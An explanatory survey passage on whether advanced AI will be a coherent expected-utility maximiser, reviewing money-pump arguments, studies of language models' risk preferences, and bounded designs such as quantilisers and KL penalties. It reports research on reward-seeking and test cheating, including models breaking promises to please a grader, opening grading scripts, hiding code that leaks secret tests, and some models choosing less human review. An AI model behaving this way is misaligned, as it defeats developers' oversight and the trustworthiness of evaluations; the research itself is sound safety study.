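The philosopher Adam Bales analysed the coherence argument separately in 2023 and rejected it for other reasons. He accepts that money pumps can support completeness, transitivity and independence, but argues that they cannot support continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion. Each payment removes some risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish.

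Bales also doubts that capable agents will always avoid exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because nobody runs money pumps on them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

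Incoherent preferences do an agent no harm if nobody exploits them. To exploit them, someone would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. People who take advantage of others mostly use better information, economic power or threats, all of which also work against a perfectly coherent agent. Becoming more coherent also takes computation. Working out consistent choices across every possible situation would take more than any real system has, and an agent might do better to use that effort on something else, such as understanding the stock market.

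An incoherent agent may even have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could design a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor would pay to swap C for A, but the original agent prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for something worse.

These points count against the claim that capable agents will be fully coherent, but Bales accepts a weaker claim, that development will probably push AI systems towards coherence in the situations they often meet, particularly where people could profit from their mistakes. He also thinks a formal model could leave out continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. But he argues that even if we could prove that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from this unless we also knew something about its utility function.

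### Does everything maximise something?

This last point is best known from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who made it in 2018. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 each time the agent does what its policy specifies, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 once it has done anything else. The agent maximises this function whatever it does. The robot that only twitches was one example, and a robot that always chooses the option labelled "A" is another.

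Even the academic in the dean's office fits. She may value having contract A after three trades more than having it after none, and in that case she got what she wanted for her $60. Gustafsson rules out this interpretation by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. That restriction is reasonable in a theory of rationality, but an AI system might care about differences that no rational person would.

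Most worries about maximisers depend on advanced AI pursuing goals in the ordinary sense, and Shah concluded that coherence arguments can't show that it will. Without uncertainty, the axioms would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and nobody would expect an agent to take over the world merely because it ranks outcomes consistently. Shah thought people might well build goal-directed agents anyway, for practical reasons rather than because a theorem requires it.

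One reply is that the coherence argument was always about agents that already care about results. If a delivery robot cares about how many parcels arrive, driving in circles wastes fuel it could have used for deliveries, and it doesn't matter that some other utility function would reward driving in circles. The argument then implies that the robot should trade off fuel, time and parcels consistently, which is a real constraint on its behaviour. Shah could accept this, because the reply assumes the goal-directedness that he said the theorems don't prove.

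Katja Grace gave a different reply in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) and a related post, both for AI Impacts. She agrees that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can make some kinds more likely. For her, the relevant test is whether the agent's actions fit the preferences it actually has. An observer can always invent preferences that would justify the twitching robot's behaviour, but if the robot wants something else and can notice the conflict, it has a reason to change.

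She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

Grace expects this pressure to make an agent's preferences consistent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent, and it can change its own preferences. The agent's owners can also apply pressure. In one of Grace's examples, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The person then has a reason to correct the AI.

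Grace also guesses that an agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on about twelve as it becomes more coherent. It is unlikely to start preferring one exact sequence of trades, or to start twitching. Because it wastes less, it will pursue roughly its old aims more effectively. Similarly, a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans will achieve less than one that sticks to a single plan. Coherence would therefore tend to make agents more goal-directed.

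Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries. An AI system that can inspect and edit itself might change much faster. However, the pressure doesn't apply to a system that has nothing resembling preferences.

### Does training select for maximisers?

Training might turn AI agents into maximisers even if nobody tries to exploit them. Yudkowsky has defended the coherence argument in this way. Reinforcement learning usually grades an agent by its results, which are worse if the agent runs in circles. Training should therefore remove circular preferences, along with any strange utility function that would justify them. Competition adds to the effect, because companies keep the systems that achieve the most. The process may also be hard to reverse if agents protect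 their goals, as Omohundro expected.

This is a stronger argument than the one from money pumps, because it explains why an agent would care about results in the first place. But rewarding an agent for results doesn't guarantee that it will choose its actions by considering them. In the simplest policy-gradient method, training changes the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

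where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, G is the return that followed and α sets the size of the step. If the return was high, the agent becomes more likely to take the same action in similar situations. The return determines how much the parameters change, but the policy need not contain any representation of it.

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in flats where the charger always stands beside a red door. One policy looks for the charger, and another goes to the red door. Both earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Their results differ only when someone moves the charger. If the developers vary its position during training, the policy that goes to the red door earns less reward, and training favours the one that looks for the charger. So the more varied the training is, the more strongly it selects for agents that pursue results, and general-purpose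 agents need a lot of variety.

The training objective may also differ from expected reward. Developers often add a bonus for randomness, or entropy, so that the agent keeps trying new actions. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5 and two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises this objective takes the better action only 88% of the time. When two actions are equally good, tossing a coin between them scores higher than always choosing either one. That breaks the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options is as good as each of them. Even an agent trained to the optimum of this objective would not maximise expected reward unless its developers removed the randomness afterwards.

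Developers can also avoid rewarding distant results by training an agent to imitate people, or by grading each step on its immediate effect and an overseer's opinion of it. An agent that learned the step-by-step objective perfectly might still be a maximiser, but it would maximise approval of its next step, which gives it less reason to make long-term plans for gaining power. As with the trading program, though, results are often easier to grade than actions, so companies in a hurry may prefer to train on results.

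Finally, training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers reward enough. Suppose a cycle in an agent's preferences lowers reward by 3% in one training episode out of a million and has no effect on reward in the others. The average loss is 3 parts in 100 million. Ordinary variation between episodes would hide a difference that small, so training would probably leave the cycle in place.

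## What trained AI systems do

The simplest way to look for a utility function in a language model is to ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes and see whether one set of utilities fits its answers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a normal random variable with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

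P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

An expected-utility maximiser must do more than rank outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included lotteries among the options and fitted a separate utility to each lottery. If a model satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a lottery's utility should be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so an even chance of outcomes worth 2 and 0 should be worth 1. The fitted utilities of lotteries came closer to these averages in larger models, which also gave fewer cyclic answers. The models had some preferences that nobody had meant to teach them, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

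*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models obey the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, scoring each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered at once. The latter often broke even basic axioms, so Tak and colleagues estimated utilities only for reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, this model almost always took the option with the higher expected value. It weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, and its utility for gains was nearly linear.

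It also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility. Suppose the unknown bet is on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A maximiser would prefer the known bet to a bet on red only if it thought red had less than an even chance. If it also preferred the known bet to a bet on black, it would have to give both colours less than an even chance, and the two probabilities wouldn't add up to 1.

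The model's risk neutrality also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told it to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds.

### Whether preferences affect effort

If a model's fitted utilities are its goals, it should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models. Using Mazeika and colleagues' method, they fitted each model's utilities for outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and public policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, and about 89% in the worst case.

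The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical failure reports for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if an entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without being shown the sponsor's promise. The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

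| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort instead of no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The outcomes that the models preferred made no reliable difference to their work. The 95% confidence interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Asking the models to make an effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

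The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they didn't ignore everything the prompt said about consequences, though they may not have believed the sponsor was real. Training to avoid harmful requests may explain the worse work, and it could have this effect without giving models any general interest in outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. A fitted utility function can therefore predict a model's answers and some of its advice without predicting how hard it works.

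### Utility functions from work contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, estimated utilities from decisions about work. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success paid $1 and a failure cost $1, and half of the contracts were for tasks that the model could complete. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. For each level of profit w, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold t, such that the model accepted contracts when its stated chance was above t and declined them when it was below. At the threshold, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the two:

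t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, we can solve for the other utilities one at a time. For example, if t is 0.6 when w = 0, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar then lowers utility 1.5 times as much as winning a dollar raises it, so the model is risk-averse.

Every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, and its decisions were roughly consistent with its thresholds. But the decisions were often poor because the models were overconfident. On average, they predicted success on more than half of the contracts, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided fairly rationally, given what they believed about their abilities.

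The evidence that the models were maximising is weaker than it looks. Any threshold between 0 and 1 leads to a utility function that rises with profit, so this part of the test could not have failed. The test does show that the models applied fairly consistent thresholds. The method also assumes that the models believed the chances they stated. A model that said 70% but acted as if its chance were 50% would look risk-averse, even if it cared only about expected profit.

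### A trend towards expected value

Older models don't always fit a standard theory of choice. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one, so the gambles the model tended to choose came up more often.

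Under expected utility, the trade-off between prizes doesn't depend on the starting odds. If $50 has half the utility of $100, a one-point rise in the chance of $100 always makes up for a two-point fall in the chance of $50. Gemma's choices matched neither this pattern nor the predictions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from expected utility. But Zhu and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and used only one set of parameters for prospect theory, so a statistical test might find a better match.

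Newer models are much closer to maximising expected value. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble, which was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral agent would also score 9.5 if it chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10 over the gamble.

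Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and classified the explanations these models gave using two other models. Most of the older models usually calculated the expected value correctly, but let details of the situation outweigh it more often than the newer models did. GPT-4o never discussed the situation in 35% of the answers where it picked the option with the higher expected value, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

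In one scenario, an AI system chooses what share of its decisions it can make without human review. It can take a fixed share or a gamble with an even chance of 80% or 10%, which averages 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a sure 34% because 45 is more than 34. Claude Opus 5 accepted a sure 14% over the gamble, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its mistakes. These explanations may not be the models' real reasons, but the choices are still informative. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini weren't told that more independence was better, yet they treated the percentage as if it were their utility, so the problem is their utility function, not the averaging.

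Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models departed from risk neutrality only when investing teachers' pensions. The trend towards expected value is therefore not an inevitable result of greater capability. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, out of the analysis because it refused to answer so often.

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the amount of money at stake. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. All four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been almost exactly risk-neutral about tokens. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at its full average when that was $10, but at about 8% less when it was $10 million. For Opus 5, the reduction grew from about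 5% to 15%. An agent with the utility √x would value the gamble at about 7% less than its average at any scale, and one with logarithmic utility at about 13% less. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not risk-neutral about money in general. All of the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how the models would respond to tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

### Caution across different tasks

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that is cautious with money might be reckless elsewhere. Six models and 100 people did three simulated tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing in a changing market. They also rated the danger from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues compared these ratings with the participants' actions to distinguish a willingness to take risks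 from a failure to notice them.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most daring, in all three tasks. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the most daring in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone-task ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, which could easily be chance with six models. The models also varied less than the people did.

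If the pattern holds for more models, a company could learn something about how a model will invest from how it flies. But a model could look consistently cautious without having a utility function, simply by slowing down or spending less whenever its danger rating passed 60.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

Questions about gambles don't show whether a model pursues the reward it received in training. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies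 of a model on different sets of them. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and the model's users or developers preferred the opposite, while the other set reversed these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models responded to the preferences.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task.

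| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion made the odds of breaking the promise about twice as high in the early version and 68 times as high in the late one. The documents always described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version was mostly doing what the grader rewarded rather than what its developers preferred. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was also close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so it may already have been acting as if completion was what counted.

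The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed relatively little over training.

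Some versions were open about their reasons. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user.

These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the released o3 may behave differently. The test also measures only how much a belief about the grader changes behaviour, so it can't be used to determine whether a model wants approval for its own sake or is trying to avoid being modified. Still, it is better evidence about goals than a questionnaire, because the models were doing a task and the experiment changed only what they believed about the parties' preferences.

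Varied training may make reward-seeking more common, for the same reason that it favours a cleaning robot that looks for its charger over one that goes to the red door (see the previous section). Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in 100 episodes, while working out what the grader will check might help in all 1,000. With 500 kinds of task, the habit can earn reward in only two episodes.

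In the toy model of this effect in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more general mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared different stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

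A reward-seeker may differ from the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that it may care only about the reward for its current actions. Different copies then have no common goal to work towards, and satisfying them may take few resources. But Redwood Research still expects reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk of loss of control if they become far more capable than people.

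### Cheating on tests

Cheating is easier to observe than reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that would reveal information about the secret tests. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests, the early and late versions of o3 also opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of attempts.

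Frequent cheating doesn't prove that a model is reasoning about reward, since it may simply repeat tricks that worked in training. Infrequent cheating doesn't rule it out either, because a reward-seeker that recognised a test for cheating would behave honestly to get a good score. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between those and users' preferences as a test, and wrote code in the style users preferred. This is one reason the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead.

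### Long tasks

A model has more time to drift away from its instructions during a long task than when answering a single question. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave language models simple simulations that lasted many rounds. In some, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target, and in others it had to balance several goals. Some runs went well to the end, but often the model did well at first and then began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring the target or the other goals. It usually didn't recover.

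The result shows that a system can act like a runaway maximiser without having had that goal from the start. The models behaved like maximisers with a linear utility function, but they had shown earlier in the same runs that they could follow the instructions. A model that had fallen into copying its own recent actions might behave in the same way.

Other long tasks produce more random failures. Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by dividing a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

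incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, a variance of 16 and an incoherence of 1. A perfect maximiser of the wrong objective would resemble the first model if only one option were best under that objective.

Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks they studied, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

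This is limited evidence against the view that AI agents are near-perfect maximisers. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while both kinds of error shrink. An agent that exploited a different loophole in every attempt could also look incoherent, even though it pursued a high score each time.

The finding is compatible with Mikaelson and colleagues' evidence that newer models answer more consistently, because that evidence concerns one-step choices between a gamble and a sure sum, which simple arithmetic can solve. A model that makes the choice that fits its goal 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of doing so 200 times in a row.

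An agent's estimates of its chance of success can also get worse during a task. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, ten models repaired software and estimated this chance after each action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Questionnaires therefore give limited evidence about agents that act over long periods. They can show that a model can calculate expected values, does so when a question calls for it, and makes some choices that break the axioms. But a model usually answers each question afresh, so its answers don't show whether it would keep the same goal through weeks of work, or protect that goal from change. Multiple-choice questions also supply the options. The chess robot was dangerous because it came up with a plan to break into a data centre, and a choice between a gamble and a sure sum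 can't show whether a model would come up with such a plan. Mikaelson and colleagues plan to investigate next whether their risk profiles predict reward hacking or breaches of safety rules.

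## Agents that limit how hard they optimise

A flawed objective is most harmful when an agent searches hard for the highest score, so designers could try building agents that accept a lower one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the best-known version of this idea, satisficing, in the 1950s. He doubted that people have the time or information to find the best option, and thought they usually look for one that is good enough. In AI safety, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

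A chess robot that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of winning has no reason to break into the data centre, but it could still choose to, because that plan, with a 99.9% chance, also passes. The threshold doesn't determine which passing plan the robot picks, so the robot's safety depends on how it chooses among them, which the designer hasn't specified.

An expected-value threshold also allows some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, imagined an agent that wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so the agent accepts it. Capping utility at nine paperclips would rule the gamble out, but an agent that maximises this capped utility might still count its paperclips over and over to become slightly more certain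 that it had nine.

Armstrong's main argument was that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser's choices have at least as high an expected utility and rewriting itself may be easier than working out a good plan. In another commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

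Sally could avoid the rewrite by planning in advance to refuse the nine, but then she would be acting like a maximiser. A satisficer that couldn't change its own code might still build a separate maximiser, which could keep maximising after the satisficer had reached its threshold. Armstrong's argument shows only that a threshold doesn't stop satisficers from doing either of these things, not that they will.

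*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by setting minimum scores for secondary qualities such as harmlessness, instead of maximising every quality. Its hypothesis is that people find most answers above a certain score acceptable. Developers can choose the minimum by using GPT-4 to judge which answers are better. This method optimises less hard against each reward model, but a harmful answer still passes if the harmlessness model wrongly scores it above the minimum.

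### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design in 2015 that does specify how to choose among good options. Her quantiliser starts from a base policy, such as the distribution of actions that people might take in its place, and a fraction q. It then takes three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
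3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

If the base policy gives equal probability to 1,000 plans and q is 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best ten. When q is 1, it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the plans the base policy might choose.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops most actions and multiplies the probability of the rest by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the utility function leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, then

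Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. The designer needs to know only that the base policy does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful. If one person in a million would break into a data centre to win a chess match, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most 1 in 10,000, while a maximiser with the same utility function would do so for certain.

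The same bound limits the chance that a quantiliser will build a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives this as a reply to objections like Armstrong's. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantiliser will rarely build one if the base policy rarely does.

Taylor also proved that quantilization has the highest expected utility of any strategy that keeps every action within 1/q times its base probability. Ryan Carey's post *When to Use Quantilization* explains why the limit has to cover every action. If an agent makes one action much more likely than the base policy does, all the hidden harm might be in that action. This can happen even if the agent gets a bonus for choosing common actions, because it still chooses the single action with the highest total of utility and bonus.

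Tom Everitt and colleagues calculated how much a quantiliser can lose in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent can stay in any state and gets a reward between 0 and 1 there, but in a few corrupt states it observes a high reward when the true reward is 0. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and at least 3.2% of states have an observed reward of 0.968 or more, a quantiliser that picks at random from those high-reward states has at most about a 3% chance (0.1/3.2) of picking a corrupt one. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.97 × 0.968 = 0.94, while a maximiser could get 0.

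It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state, where the observed reward is slightly below the maximum, and every other action leads to the same corrupt state. If there are 100 actions, an agent that often acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that chooses between the two states picks each one half the time.

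### When the bound is too weak

If the base policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a bound of 100 times that chance gives no protection. The quantiliser reaches this bound when the disastrous actions are also the top-scoring ones. For example, if 1% of the base policy's trades are illegal and these are the most profitable, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 always breaks the law.

As q gets smaller, the agent's scores improve, but the limit on harm loosens much faster. The table shows the average score of the chosen action if scores under the base policy are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

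| q | Average score | Largest possible harm, relative to the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

The risk of disaster grows with repeated use. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 1,000 decisions and 63% after 10,000. If the person who provided the base policy has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing one per decision, their chance after 10,000 decisions is only about 1%.

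A quantiliser can increase risk even more when the harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each with a probability of 1%. The base policy's risk is one in a million. A quantiliser that makes each choice separately with q = 0.1 may take each action with a probability of 10%, which makes the risk one in a thousand. The limit on how much it can multiply the base policy's risk has grown from 10 to 1,000. Choosing a whole plan at once restores the limit of 10, but the agent then selects only once, from the best tenth of plans, instead of improving on the base policy at every step.

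*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step tasks in which the hidden harm adds up over time. It shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so limited optimisation need not be fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. But the result doesn't cover a disaster that depends on the whole sequence of actions unless the model's states record enough of the past.

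### Quantilisers in three games

The guarantee assumes that actions may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analysed what happens without this assumption. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The last case may fit general-purpose agents best, because even ordinary human actions can have enormous long-run effects.

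Carey also tested quantilisers in three games with misleading proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent is supposed to drive out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forwards without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which an agent can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers imitated the highest-scoring recordings of human play.

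The quantilisers achieved higher true rewards than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three games. In Hopper, the strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, also did much better than plain imitation of all the recordings. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. A quantiliser trained on recordings has little to learn from when q is small. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would learn from only about four.

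### Penalising distance from the base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They optimise the model for a reward model's score U minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

average U − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Marklund and colleagues use the same trade-off for Goldilocks' Law, with 1/β as the optimisation pressure λ. A quantiliser drops every answer below its cut-off and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same number, whereas the KL penalty raises probabilities gradually as the score rises.

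*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much the average score can rise under this penalty. At the optimum, the gain is exactly

β × [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

Developers can estimate this gain from the original model's answers before training anything. In the paper's tests, best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, came close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. The result departs further from the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and β shrinks. Averaging several reward models helps only when their errors differ.

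Unlike a quantiliser, a KL penalty doesn't cap how much more likely any single answer can become. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base policy, and it never makes any answer more than 100 times as likely. Similarly, best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely. A KL limit restricts only an average, so the probability of a rare answer can grow enormously. If an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and all the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.15.

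### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can be useless when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true usefulness and X is the reward model's error. If U is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

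The proof works by shifting a little probability to answers with enormous scores. Suppose an answer from the original model scores more than t with probability 1/t³, for every t ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. For some large t, a new policy raises the probability of scoring more than t to 10/t and otherwise acts like the original.

| t | Original chance of scoring more than t | New chance | KL divergence | Largest gain at this KL if scores were normal |
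|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The average score rises to more than 16 in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The last column is for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, where the possible gain shrinks along with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove the same for every light-tailed distribution. So if usefulness is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have a very high average score and be almost exactly as useful as the original model.

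They call this result catastrophic Goodhart because the optimisation achieves nothing, though the model hardly changes. This is much milder than the disasters that Marklund and colleagues study. The outcome would be worse if the rare high-scoring answers did serious harm, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Another theorem shows that the construction works for language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its reward depends only on the finished text. Any change to the probabilities of finished texts can therefore be made by changing how the model chooses tokens, so a model could in principle follow the policies in the proof.

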